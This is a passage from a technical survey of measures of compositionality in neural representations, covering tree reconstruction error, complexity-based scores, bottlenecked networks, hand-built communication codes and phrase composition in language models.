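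The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the original meanings are data that a theory has to preserve. If they are, a claim of compositionality can be refuted by a single pair of synonyms that change the meaning of a larger expression when one is swapped for the other. No evidence could refute the claim if we may replace the original meanings with anything from which they can be recovered.

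TRE fits Westerståhl's position, because the evaluator measures the model's representations and may not replace them. But this does little to stop an unrestricted composition function from fitting almost anything. Westerståhl's argument relies on synonyms, which vectors don't have, and the solver can still invent representations for any parts that the model never produces on their own. The evaluator therefore has to restrict the composition function in some other way.

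### Limiting the class of functions

Andreas solves this by fixing the form of the composition function in advance, either completely, as with addition, or except for some learned parameters, as with the matrices $A$ and $B$. Zadrozny had proposed a similar restriction for language, calling a semantics *systematic* if its functions belong to a chosen class, such as polynomials.

Numerals show how such a restriction works. If we split off the last digit, so that 107 is ⟨10, 7⟩, a numeral's value is ten times the first part plus the second. This is a polynomial of degree one with three coefficients, so three numerals are enough to determine it, and we can test it on all the others. If we split off the first digit instead, fitting 11, 12 and 21 gives the same rule, but under that rule 111 has the value 21. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial of any degree works for all numerals split this way.

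No function works in that case, because 7 and 07 collide. If we leave out the digit 0, the collision disappears and a composition function exists. It multiplies the first part by ten once for each digit in the second part, then adds the second part. For 1 and 11 this gives 100 + 11 = 111. Zadrozny's argument still rules out every polynomial, because a polynomial that was right for all second parts of one length would have to use the same multiplier for every other length, and would give wrong values there.

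So a narrow class can reject a rule that takes one sentence to state. A high TRE under addition may mean that the representations follow no rule, or that they follow a simple rule other than addition. But a narrow class also makes the score easy to compute, and for addition with squared distance, the score is exact. A class that is too wide accepts too much. Zadrozny notes that if we don't limit the degree, some polynomial will give any values we like to a finite set of expressions. Large neural networks raise the same worry when used as composition functions.

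### Charging for complexity

Another approach is to allow any function but penalize it for the length of its description, so that a short rule is preferred to a lookup table. Zadrozny takes this approach in a later paper, *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, using an example of ten verbs and a hundred nouns whose 1,000 combinations all have regular meanings except "kick bucket". Tables that make the whole set compositional take roughly 30,000 symbols. A search that repeatedly merges words into classes whenever this shortens the description finds a grammar of fewer than 300 symbols, with a separate rule for the idiom. Zadrozny therefore redefines a compositional semantics as the shortest one that satisfies the homomorphism condition, with as wide a coverage as possible.

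Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, develop a related idea into a score for neural representations. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*: $K(Z)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the representations $Z$, and $K(Z|W)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs them when it receives $W$ as input. Here $W$ contains a "sentence" for each representation, meaning a string of discrete symbols. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for $Z$ writes out these sentences, turns each one into a vector with a function $g$, and then corrects whatever errors remain. The score is

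$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z|W)} = 1 + \frac{K(p_w) + K(W|p_w)}{K(g) + K(Z|W, g)},$$

where $p_w$ is a probability distribution that lets the program write the sentences compactly. The top of the second fraction is the cost of the sentences, and the bottom is the cost of getting from the sentences to the representations. The last term, $K(Z|W, g)$, corresponds to reconstruction error, counted in bits. $K(g)$ is the charge for complexity, which TRE lacks. It covers both the vectors for the individual words and the rule that combines them, so moving a lookup table from the rule into the words, as Zadrozny's theorem does, doesn't make it free.

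Suppose there are ten words, every sentence has four of them, and each representation takes 400 bits. If the representations are arbitrary, $g$ has to be a table with 10,000 entries, which takes 4 million bits. If each representation is four 100-bit word vectors concatenated, $g$ needs only the ten word vectors, which take 1,000 bits, plus a short instruction to concatenate. In a sample of 100,000 representations, the sentences take about 1.33 million bits in both cases. If we ignore the small terms, $C(Z)$ is about 1.3 for the arbitrary representations and about 1,300 for the concatenated ones.

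The numerator, $K(Z)$, addresses a different problem. TRE rates a model as perfectly compositional if it represents every input by the same vector, like the speaker that sends aaaa for every object. $C(Z)$ gives such a model a score close to 1, the minimum, because the shortest program stores the vector once and needs no informative sentences, so the numerator and denominator are nearly equal. For Elmoznino and colleagues, being able to express many different things is part of what makes a representation compositional.

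No algorithm can compute $C(Z)$ exactly, because it is a ratio of Kolmogorov complexities, which are uncomputable. A compression method gives an upper bound on each complexity, but the ratio of two upper bounds can be too high or too low. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated $C(Z)$ only for synthetic representations whose generating program they knew. For other cases, they outline an estimator that would train a neural network to compress the representations into discrete sentences, but warn that its results may depend on the architecture, training settings and amount of data. They also concede that measures with tighter constraints, such as linear ones, may be more stable.

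The score also depends on sample size. If we draw 10 million representations in the example instead of 100,000, the table still takes 4 million bits but the sentences take 133 million, and $C(Z)$ for the arbitrary representations rises from 1.3 to about 34. We should therefore only compare scores from samples of similar size.

A variant, $C^L(Z)$, takes the sentences as given, much as TRE takes the derivations as given, and is easier to estimate. Elmoznino and colleagues applied it to communication games, with the speaker's messages as the sentences and the objects as $Z$. To estimate $K(Z|W)$, they trained a network to predict objects from messages, adding data gradually and counting the bits needed to correct its prediction for each new item. If the code is regular, the network needs few correction bits after a few examples, but if the code is arbitrary, it continues to need many. Ordinary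 training produced codes that scored 1, and codes scored higher when the researchers periodically reset the agents and had them first learn from the previous generation's messages. Because $K(Z)$ was known in this experiment, imperfect prediction could only lower the estimated score. A score of 1 therefore shows that the network found no regularity, though it may have missed some.

### Limiting what the parts can carry

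Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, were inspired by TRE but used a neural network as the composition function. Their network was a Tree-LSTM, which works up a tree and computes a vector for each node from the vectors of its children. They added a bottleneck to stop the network from passing everything it has read up to the top node and processing it all there. One version adds noise to the vectors and penalizes the information that gets through. Of two simpler versions, one uses heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the vectors during training, and the other makes the vectors smaller.

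They first tested the idea on arithmetic expressions such as (10 − (5 + 3)), and changed the meaning of 0 in some of them. In the left half of an expression, 0 kept its usual value, but in the right half it took the value of the first number in the whole expression. So ((3 + 0) − (5 + 0)) equals 3 − (5 + 3) = −5, not −2. To combine the halves correctly, the network needs not only their values but also the first number in the left half and the fact that the right half contains a 0. Such exceptions made up 12% of the training data.

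The ordinary Tree-LSTM came close to the right answers even on the exceptions, so a tree-shaped network need not compose locally. Bottlenecks hurt its performance on the exceptions far more than on the regular sums. Dankers and Titov used this difference to measure how compositional individual inputs are. One version of their measure freezes the ordinary network and trains a second network, with a bottleneck, to solve the task while matching the first one's vectors. It then ranks the inputs by the remaining distance between the two networks' vectors. Most of the exceptions ranked near the non-compositional end. Once the bottleneck was tight enough, its exact strength mattered little.

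Film reviews were a harder test, because nobody had labelled which sentences were compositional. Sarcastic sentences, and those whose sentiment reversed that of their parts, tended to rank as less compositional, which is at least plausible. On this task, however, training the second network to match the first worked less well than training the two separately and aligning their vectors afterwards. The strength of the bottleneck also needed tuning, and with extreme compression the network could no longer do the task properly. Dankers and Titov give as further limitations that the method requires known trees and that its strict notion of compositionality treats language essentially like arithmetic.

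A bottleneck limits how much information about the parts reaches the next step, but not how complicated that step may be. The limit works well against dependencies between distant parts of a large tree. In the two-by-two example, however, the lookup table needs only a colour and a shape, and even a tight bottleneck can let those through. For derivations with only two primitives, the evaluator still has to restrict the composition function itself.

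## Additive, linear and nonlinear composition functions compared

Evaluators who compute TRE mostly use one of three composition functions: addition, a linear function with learned matrices, or a small neural network. A linear function can do everything addition can, and a wide enough network can approximate any linear function as closely as we like. So the true minimum error can't rise as we move from addition to a network, but it also becomes easier to get a low error on representations with no structure.

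### What each function can express

Addition gives the same result in any order, so it reconstructs "houseboat" and "boathouse" as the same vector. It also ignores brackets, so ⟨⟨green, square⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨green, triangle⟩, ⟨blue, square⟩⟩ share one reconstruction. If the model's vectors for the two scenes are a distance $d$ apart, the best shared reconstruction lies halfway between them and leaves a mean squared error of $d^2/4$. An additive TRE therefore tests whether a representation is a sum of vectors for its parts.

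Linear composition, $A\theta + B\theta'$, distinguishes places in the tree. For the first of those two scenes it gives

$$A^2\eta_{\text{green}} + AB\,\eta_{\text{square}} + BA\,\eta_{\text{blue}} + B^2\eta_{\text{triangle}}.$$

Linear composition multiplies each primitive's embedding by one matrix for every step between it and the top of the tree, $A$ for a left branch and $B$ for a right branch. A square contributes $AB\,\eta_{\text{square}}$ in the first object and $B^2\eta_{\text{square}}$ in the second, so the two scenes can now have different reconstructions. Depth also affects the reconstruction, since ⟨⟨a, b⟩, c⟩ gives $A^2\eta_a + AB\,\eta_b + B\eta_c$ while ⟨a, ⟨b, c⟩⟩ gives $A\eta_a + BA\,\eta_b + B^2\eta_c$.

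But a part's contribution still can't depend on its sibling. A square in the first object contributes the same vector whether the object is green or blue. The formula links green to square only by recording that both belong to the first object, and this breaks down if the model doesn't care which object comes first. Suppose it represents a green square and a green triangle identically in either order. An exact fit then requires

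$$AB(\eta_{\text{square}} - \eta_{\text{triangle}}) = B^2(\eta_{\text{square}} - \eta_{\text{triangle}}),$$

and once this holds, the two scenes from before share a reconstruction again. A linear TRE can therefore be high for a model that keeps colours and shapes together perfectly well but treats a scene as an unordered set.

When each primitive always appears in the same position in the tree, linear composition has no advantage over addition. In the two-by-two example, colours are always on the left and shapes on the right. Addition gives the same results if $A\eta_{\text{red}}$ and $B\eta_{\text{square}}$ are used as the vectors for red and square, so TRE with squared distance is still 0.25, and no choice of matrices removes the remainder (0, 2).

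One additive fit had an error only on the blue circle, which it missed by (0, 2). A neural network can remove this error with a hidden unit that switches on only when blue and circle occur together and adds (0, 2) to the output. This would work just as well if the error were due to noise. With one such unit for each combination, the network becomes a lookup table that fits almost anything.

### Two meanings of "trivial"

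The word "trivial" has two unrelated uses in this literature. A trivial solution, such as the lookup table that gets zero error, is a failure of measurement. *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) defines a *trivially compositional code* as one in which a complex message always means the intersection of what its parts mean. For example, "blue circle" applies to whatever is both blue and a circle. There is nothing wrong with such a code, and a low TRE for it can be informative.

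Animal calls include both trivial and non-trivial composition. On one analysis, each call in a titi monkey's sequence adds its own information about the threat, and the sequence means all of it together. Campbell's monkeys have an eagle alarm, "hok", and a general alarm, "krak", and can add "-oo" to either to make it less severe. This combination is non-trivial because the suffix has no separate meaning to intersect with the alarm's. English adjectives can be non-trivial too. Steinert-Threlkeld points out that if Jakub is a skillful rock climber and also a cook, it doesn't follow that he is a skillful cook, because what "skillful" adds depends on the noun.

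Most communication games between neural networks require only trivial combinations. Korbak and colleagues suspected that researchers had therefore designed their measures for this case and would mistake any other kind of compositionality for a lack of it.

### Nine codes and seven measures

To test this, they wrote nine codes by hand instead of training agents, so they knew the rule behind each one. The main set of objects combined 25 colours with 25 shapes. Several of the codes assign numbers to the colours and shapes and do arithmetic on those numbers.

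| Code | How it forms a message |
|---|---|
| Trivially compositional | One letter for the colour, then one for the shape |
| Order-sensitive | The same, but with shared letters: d means blue in first place and square in second |
| Negation | A colour letter, then x for a box or !x for a circle |
| Context-sensitive | Names the colour, the shape or both, depending on what the listener needs |
| Entangled | One letter for colour number minus shape number, one for their sum, both modulo a fixed number |
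| Rotated | The same difference and sum, without the modulo |
| Diagonal | One letter for the sum, one for the smaller of the shape number and the highest colour number minus the colour number |
| Holistic | A random pair of letters for each object, never used twice |
| Random | Each letter drawn at random, so objects can share a message |

Korbak and colleagues count the six codes from order-sensitive to diagonal as non-trivially compositional, and the last two as not compositional at all.

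The codes were scored with linear TRE and six other measures. Topographic similarity is the correlation between distances between derivations and distances between messages. Positional disentanglement is high when the letter in a given position is much more informative about one attribute than about the other, and bag-of-words disentanglement applies the same test to letter counts. Context independence measures how consistently a symbol and a concept go together, and conflict count adds up departures from each symbol's main meaning. Generalisation is the accuracy of a listener network on a fifth of the objects after training on the rest.

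Nearly all the measures gave the trivially compositional code a high score and the holistic and random codes low ones. Most also gave low scores to non-trivial codes. Measures other than TRE gave high scores to, at best, the simplest of these, such as negation and order-sensitivity. (Conflict count is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive codes.) Linear TRE was the only measure to give all six high scores.

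The entangled code shows why the other metrics fail. In Korbak and colleagues' examples, the message for a blue square is ii, for a green square dd, and for a green circle if. Changing only the blue square's colour changes both letters, while changing both its colour and shape changes just one. Topographic similarity is higher when larger differences in meaning go with larger differences between messages, which is the opposite of the pattern here. Positional disentanglement is zero because each letter is as informative about colour as about shape.

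They then repeated the TRE measurements with addition and with a neural network,

$$\theta * \theta' = W_2 \tanh(W_{11}\theta + W_{12}\theta' + b_1) + b_2,$$

which had 50 hidden units. Addition gave much the same scores as linear composition, as we should expect, since every concept in these derivations has a fixed place. The network gave a low error even to the holistic and random codes, so its low error for the other codes is no evidence of structure. It also gave the context-sensitive code a poor score. A wide enough network could have imitated the linear function that did well on this code, so either 50 units were too few or the solver stopped in a bad place. The same network was thus too flexible for some codes and unsuccessful on another, and a larger one might only have made the first problem worse.

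### How linear composition fits the entangled code

Linear composition does well on the entangled code even though each letter depends on the colour and shape together and linear composition doesn't let them interact. This is possible because Korbak and colleagues' cross-entropy error treats the reconstruction as a set of scores for the possible letters. Colour and shape have to contribute separately to the scores, but the highest-scoring letter can still depend on the combination of the two.

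Suppose the colour has number $a$ and the shape number $b$, and the correct letter is the one for $a - b$. Let the colour contribute $2sa - s^2/2$ to the score of the letter for difference $s$, and let the shape contribute $-2sb - s^2/2$. The total is

$$2s(a-b) - s^2 = (a-b)^2 - \big(s-(a-b)\big)^2,$$

which is largest when $s = a - b$. With colour 3 and shape 1, for instance, the letters for differences of 1, 2 and 3 score 3, 4 and 3. The right letter always wins, so scaling up the scores brings the error towards zero. The letter for the sum works in the same way.

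Similar constructions work for the other non-trivial codes as Korbak and colleagues print them. In the order-sensitive and negation codes, each position depends on only one concept. In the diagonal code, colour and shape can each rule out the letters above their own number, and the highest remaining letter is the correct one. In the context-sensitive code, the context can raise the scores of all the colour letters or all the shape letters. Linear TRE rates these codes highly because additive letter scores are enough to fit them, not because it can handle every kind of interaction.

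The construction for the entangled code works only if the modulo never gives two differences the same letter. In the printed examples, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and the modulus is 10, so each of the nine differences from −4 to 4 has its own letter. The code comes from *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020), which uses 31 values for each attribute and a modulus of 31, so a difference of −1 gets the same letter as a difference of 30.

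The smallest code that wraps has two colours, two shapes and a modulus of 2. Its letter for the difference is x if the colour and shape have the same number and y if they don't. Let $g_a + h_b$ be the amount by which the score for y exceeds the score for x, with $g$ coming from the colour and $h$ from the shape. To get all four objects right we need

$$g_0 + h_0 < 0, \qquad g_1 + h_1 < 0, \qquad g_0 + h_1 > 0, \qquad g_1 + h_0 > 0.$$

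Adding the first two inequalities gives $g_0 + g_1 + h_0 + h_1 < 0$, and adding the last two gives $g_0 + g_1 + h_0 + h_1 > 0$. These contradict each other, so neither additive nor linear composition can reconstruct the code.

The same argument works for any number of values, provided the modulus equals that number. The objects that take a given letter include every colour once and every shape once, so any two letters give the same total on both sides and the same contradiction. The lowest cross-entropy comes from giving every letter the same score, which is equivalent to guessing. For Kharitonov and Baroni's code that is $\ln 31$, or about 3.43 per letter. A random code would normally do better, because some letters happen to go with some colours more often than others and the fit can use this. Linear TRE would therefore rank a code with a one-line rule below a random one.

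If the entangled code wraps around fully, its high score can't mean perfect reconstruction. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, the differences and sums each take 49 values, so a modulus of 49 or more would avoid the problem. The reported score makes sense for a code with such a modulus, but it is no reason to expect a low linear TRE for modular arithmetic.

The six codes may also not all be "non-trivial". Steinert-Threlkeld proves that a code must be trivially compositional if the possible states are fixed, every message is a sequence of the same length, and the listener always identifies the state exactly. The entangled code in the printed examples meets these conditions. Its first letter applies to all objects with a certain difference, its second to all objects with a certain sum, and only one object belongs to both sets. The rotated, diagonal and order-sensitive codes are trivial by the same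 reasoning, and so is the holistic code, whose letters are arbitrary. The theorem doesn't apply to the negation and context-sensitive codes, because their messages vary in length.

The entangled, rotated and diagonal codes lack what Kharitonov and Baroni call *naïve compositionality*, in which each symbol refers to one element of the input, such as a colour, whatever other symbols appear with it. Korbak and colleagues showed that linear TRE can detect regularities in codes without this property. That is useful, but it does not show that linear TRE can handle a word like "skillful", whose contribution changes with its sibling.

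Some representations need a nonlinear function. In *Func-JEPA* (2026), a network turns mathematical functions into vectors, and learned operators then predict the vector for a new function, such as the square of the original. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, picked the right target from a set of candidates at most 19.6% of the time, while nonlinear operators did so between 56.8% and 92.2% of the time. A linear map has trouble with squaring when the vectors behave linearly, because doubling a function doubles its vector but should quadruple the vector for its square, and a linear map can only double it. The nonlinear operators had also learned more than a list of pairs, since combining the squaring operator with the linearity of the vectors retrieved quadratics such as $ag^2 + bg + c$ 44.4% of the time without any training on them.

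### Phrases in language models

Nobody knows the composition function for natural language in advance, so researchers have compared several to see which fits best. Andreas used only addition. With 100-dimensional vectors for words and two-word phrases, TRE had a correlation of −0.34 with human ratings of how compositional noun compounds are, so phrases people found more compositional tended to have lower errors.

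Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested six composition functions on 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English text. They took vectors from four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and split each phrase in two according to its syntax tree. Where Andreas fitted primitives, they used the model's own vectors for the two parts, such as "green eggs" and "and ham", to predict its vector for the whole. They scored the predictions on phrases left out of the fit.

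Their "linear" function multiplies each part's vector by a single number, so it is much narrower than $A\theta + B\theta'$, which uses two full matrices. For vectors with 768 entries, those matrices would have about 1.2 million free parameters instead of two. Their "affine" function adds a constant term. They also tried plain addition, a neural network, and copying the vector of the left or right part.

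Raw cosine similarities turned out to be nearly useless for comparison with chance, because many of these models give all phrases similar vectors. With RoBERTa, plain addition reached 0.975 or more. Liu and Neubig therefore divided the distance between the prediction and the correct vector by the distance between the prediction and the vector of a random phrase. These are the ratios when the phrase vector is an average over its tokens (lower is better):

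| Function | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the left part | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Addition | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Copy the right part | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Linear (two weights) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Affine | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Neural network | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Liu and Neubig correctly conclude that an affine function captures phrase composition best in most cases, but copying the right part, which involves no composition, does almost as well. The way they split phrases probably explains much of this. The left part is often a single word, such as "he" or "the", and the right part contains the rest of the phrase. An average over the whole phrase will then be close to an average over the right part, especially when the phrase is long. Consistent with this, longer phrases had better scores for average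 vectors, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.79 in the three models for which Liu and Neubig report the relation.

The linear function can also copy the right part, by setting the left weight to zero. It did slightly worse than copying the right part for BERT and RoBERTa, which means that training didn't find the best two weights. When Liu and Neubig took each phrase's vector from a marker at the start of the text, copying the right part did about as well as the affine function for BERT. For DeBERTa, copying the left part was best, with a ratio of 0.47 against 0.94 for the affine function.

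Liu and Neubig then asked whether the phrases with the lowest errors were the ones people consider compositional. Human ratings in earlier collections, including the one Andreas used, tend to be higher for frequent phrases, so a correlation between errors and those ratings might partly reflect frequency. To avoid this, they matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. For example, they paired "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". Three people rated 1,001 phrases on a scale from 1 to 3.

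The models' scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings. The best correlation was 0.19, for RoBERTa, and several others were close to zero. When people rated an idiom as less compositional than its partner, the models' scores agreed 46% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The vectors were also a poor guide to which part of a phrase people thought mattered more. For instance, RoBERTa's vector for "noble gas" was closer to "noble" than to "gas". A function can therefore predict phrase vectors well on average even when its errors don't indicate which phrases have meanings that go beyond their parts.

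### Compound words and the role of architecture

A more recent comparison found stronger results for simple functions. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, studied 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". They took vectors from BERT and from newer embedding models by Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. Like Liu and Neubig, they predicted the vector for the whole from the model's own vectors for the parts. The average cosine similarities between the predicted and actual vectors were:

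| Function | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry failed completely. Dilation, a fourth formula that stretches one vector in the direction of the other, did about as well as addition. BERT has the highest similarities in the table, but Nagar and colleagues rank it the least compositional of the four models because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar.

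Nagar and colleagues were surprised that ridge regression, a linear method, beat the neural network. But their ridge regression is the full linear function with two matrices, and for OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional vectors it has 6,144 weights for each number it predicts. Without the penalty, a fit of this size to 8,956 compounds could explain as much as 69% of the variance in pure noise. They describe a separate test set only for the neural network. If they scored ridge regression on the same compounds they fitted it to, part of its lead over both the network and addition is due to overfitting.

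Addition has no weights to fit, so its results don't have this problem. It also worked on 625 phrases that paired 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, including unlikely pairs such as "metal papaya". For Google's and Mistral's models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was almost as close to "red ball" as "red-colored ball" was. These are good results for such a simple function, but the similarities are averages, and addition ignores order, so it gives "houseboat" and "boathouse" the same representation.

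The study also used 10,000 invented compounds, including "zoodough", "hemnut" and "widowrise". With Mistral's model, addition gave a similarity of 0.862 for the invented compounds and 0.854 for the real ones, while ridge regression gave 0.925 and 0.914. Real compounds can acquire meanings that their parts don't predict, as "hotdog" has, which may explain why the invented ones fit slightly better.

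Because the models had presumably never seen these words, Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from the training data or process. The result is good evidence that the models don't need to memorise each compound, but it doesn't show that training is irrelevant. A model can learn from other text how to combine words and then apply this to new ones, just as people who have learned English can make some sense of "zoodough". Nagar and colleagues themselves list BERT's training objective, amount of training data and size among the possible causes of its poor results.

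The experiment also has no untrained model for comparison. A network with the same architecture and random weights would not have learned how English compounds work, but it might still give "zoodough" a vector close to the sum of its parts because the strings overlap. If it did as well as the trained model, the architecture would be the better explanation, whereas a much worse result would mean that training was at least partly responsible.

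## Choosing the derivations and the parts

All these scores depend on how someone has divided the inputs into parts. Splitting "bookstore" into "book" and "store" is uncontroversial, but many inputs have more than one reasonable description. Changing the description can turn a useless additive fit into a perfect one.

### One code under two descriptions

Suppose a model represents each coloured shape by a single number. We code red as +1 and blue as −1, and square as +1 and circle as −1. The model's representation is the product of the two codes:

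| Object | Colour | Shape | Representation | Do the signs match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| Red circle | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Blue square | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |

We can repeat the earlier calculation with the derivation ⟨colour, shape⟩, additive composition and squared distance. Red square minus red circle minus blue square plus blue circle is 4. Dividing this equally among the four objects gives an error of 1 on each. The best fit reconstructs every object as 0, which we could do without knowing its colour or shape.

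Now we describe each object by whether its signs match and by its colour, so that a red square is ⟨match, red⟩ and a red circle is ⟨mismatch, red⟩. If we set match to 1, mismatch to −1 and both colours to 0, adding the primitives reproduces every representation and the error is 0. This description also uses four primitives and identifies each object uniquely, so the lower error doesn't come from extra freedom in the fit.

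TRE therefore measures compositionality relative to a derivation, and a high error may mean that the evaluator has used the wrong analysis of a regular code. A network could plausibly learn the product code if it had to put red squares and blue circles in one bin and the other two objects in another, because it would need to represent only whether the signs match. Changing the composition function to multiplication would also have given zero error here, even under ⟨colour, shape⟩.

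We can write any representation of these four objects as

$$f = m + c\,a + s\,b + cs\,d,$$

where $c$ and $s$ are the codes for colour and shape, and $m$, $a$, $b$ and $d$ are fixed vectors. Additive composition under ⟨colour, shape⟩ can reproduce everything except the last term, which leaves a mean squared error of $|d|^2$. Under ⟨match, colour⟩ it can't reproduce the shape term and leaves $|b|^2$, and under ⟨match, shape⟩ it leaves $|a|^2$. For the earlier two-by-two table of vectors, in which a red square was (2, 0), the three errors are 0.25, 2.25 and 1.25. Colour and shape were the best choice there.

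An evaluator who tries all three derivations and reports the lowest error has an advantage that readers can't see from the score. If each representation is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, one derivation chosen in advance leaves a quarter of the expected squared length unexplained, while the best of the three leaves about 5%. It is safer to fix the derivation before seeing any scores, or to run the same search on random attributes as a control.

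### Labels, parsers and scene descriptions

Most derivations have come from attribute labels, which the experimenter already has if they generated the inputs. But labels can contain information that the model never receives. In Andreas's image-classification experiment, the model received two example pictures of a concept such as "digit 8 on a black background" and had to classify whether a third picture fitted it. The derivation listed the one or two attributes that defined the concept, drawn from background colour, digit colour, digit identity and stroke type. Two pictures of a green 8 on black are equally good examples of "digit 8" and "green digit". The model has to represent them the same way in both cases, but the derivations differ, so some of the error may come from the labels.

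For phrases and sentences, the derivation usually comes from a parser, as in Liu and Neubig's study of language models. The evaluator therefore adopts the parser's theory of syntax and its mistakes. Incorrect bracketing doesn't affect the error when the composition function is addition, but it can raise the error with any function that treats its left and right inputs differently.

Pictures of several objects need a richer description. In *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning*, Wu and Goodman (2019) used TRE to test whether learning from captions makes a model's representations of images more compositional. Their pictures showed simple geometric shapes. Two of their models learned from pictures alone. One was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a picture into a vector and reconstructs the picture from it. The other was a generative adversarial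 network (GAN), which trains one network to generate pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, with an added encoder that turns pictures into vectors. The other two models, VAEVAE and VAEGAN, learned from pictures and captions together. At test time, all four received only pictures.

The derivation for a scene listed each object's colour, shape, size and horizontal and vertical position, with a fitted vector for each possible value. A small network combined the five vectors into one for the object, and the scene's reconstruction was the average over its objects. Wu and Goodman also tried a simpler derivation made from the caption, with features such as the colour and number of triangles, whose vectors they added up. These are the errors with Euclidean distance:

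| Model | Scene, linear | Scene, two-layer network | Scene, three-layer network | Caption features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE (pictures) | 4.47 | 2.81 | 2.61 | 7.52 |
| GAN (pictures) | 4.61 | 2.40 | 2.24 | 7.51 |
| VAEVAE (pictures and captions) | 3.69 | 1.96 | 1.84 | 5.95 |
| VAEGAN (pictures and captions) | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.62 | 2.30 |

The models that learned from captions had lower errors in every column, and Wu and Goodman conclude that these models' representations better reflect the objects in the scene. But how much lower the errors are depends heavily on the derivation. With caption features, VAEGAN's error is 69% below that of the best picture-only model. With the scene description and the largest network, it is 28% below. We would expect this difference if training on captions leads a model to keep what captions mention and drop the rest. Wu and Goodman point out that the caption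 features omit size, rotation and location, so recording exactly where each triangle is raises a model's error.

The composition function matters here too, since the GAN's error almost halves between the first two columns. The network may be keeping each colour together with its shape, or just fitting more flexibly.

### Fitted parts and the model's own parts

Once we have a derivation, we still have to decide which vectors represent the parts. TRE fits them, whereas Liu and Neubig used the model's own vectors, as did Nagar and colleagues. A low error with fitted vectors means that *some* assignment of vectors to parts reproduces the wholes. With the model's own vectors, it means that we can predict the wholes from what the model produces when it receives each part separately. This second claim is stronger. The model's own vectors are one possible assignment, so for the same items, distance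 and composition function, the minimum error with fitted vectors can't be higher than the error with the model's own.

Suppose a language model represents each of the four colour-shape phrases, such as "red square", as the sum of its vectors for the two words plus the same constant vector $k$. If the dataset contains only these four phrases, fitted primitives give an error of zero, because the fitted colour vectors can include $k$. Using the model's own word vectors instead gives a squared error of $|k|^2$ for each phrase.

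If we add the four single words to the dataset, no set of primitives fits both the words and the phrases exactly. Minimising squared distance moves every primitive by $0.4k$ from the model's own vector. Each word is then off by $0.4k$ and each phrase by $0.2k$, so the mean squared error is $0.1|k|^2$. If each word occurs in more phrases, the error on phrases shrinks and the error on words grows. A low error on a phrase is therefore weak evidence about the model's vectors for single words, even when those words are in the dataset.

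For noun compounds, Andreas used fitted primitives and reproduced an earlier finding by Salehi and colleagues, who had taken the word vectors as given. The choice apparently made little difference there, but it can matter more when a part is an unusual input by itself, as an isolated "and ham" may be for a model trained on whole sentences. A high error computed from the model's own vectors for the parts could then reflect how it handles fragments.

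### When nobody supplies a derivation

Andreas left open how to extend TRE to cases with no derivation oracle, and noted that the fit would then have to be solved jointly with *grammar induction*, the problem of finding the structure of sentences without any labelled trees. The minimisation becomes

$$\min_{D,\,\eta} \sum_j \delta\big(f(x_j),\, \hat f_\eta(D(x_j))\big),$$

with the derivations $D$ now among the unknowns. We can't solve for the trees first and the vectors afterwards, because the best vector for "apples" depends on what it combines with, and the best tree depends on how well the vectors fit.

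The search is also very large. A four-word sentence has 5 binary trees, a ten-word sentence has 4,862, and a twenty-word sentence has about 1.8 billion. Pictures have no words to start from, so we must invent the primitives too. Unless we restrict the choice of primitives, this has its own trivial solution, which is to make every input a primitive with its own vector. The error is then zero under any composition function. Elmoznino and colleagues' complexity-based score avoids this by penalizing longer descriptions of the parts.

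Ordinary grammar induction looks for trees that account well for sentences. Here the trees have to account for a model's representations, and the model may have learned a structure that no linguist would propose. Researchers have made this problem manageable by comparing a short list of structures, training a network to assign structures, or scoring phrases without fitting any vectors.

### Comparing role schemes

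In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) compared six possible structures for the same representations. They used *tensor product representations*, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990. Each symbol in a sequence is a *filler* that occupies a *role*, such as first place. The filler and role each have a vector, and we bind them by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. If the digit 5 has the vector (1, 2) and first place has (3, 1), their binding is a table with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The representation of the whole sequence is the sum of its bindings.

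To approximate an existing network, McCoy and colleagues chose a role scheme, then fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final matrix $M$ to minimise the mean squared error against the network's own vectors:

$$\hat f(x) = M\,\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_i r_i \otimes f_i\Big) = \sum_i M_{r_i} f_i.$$

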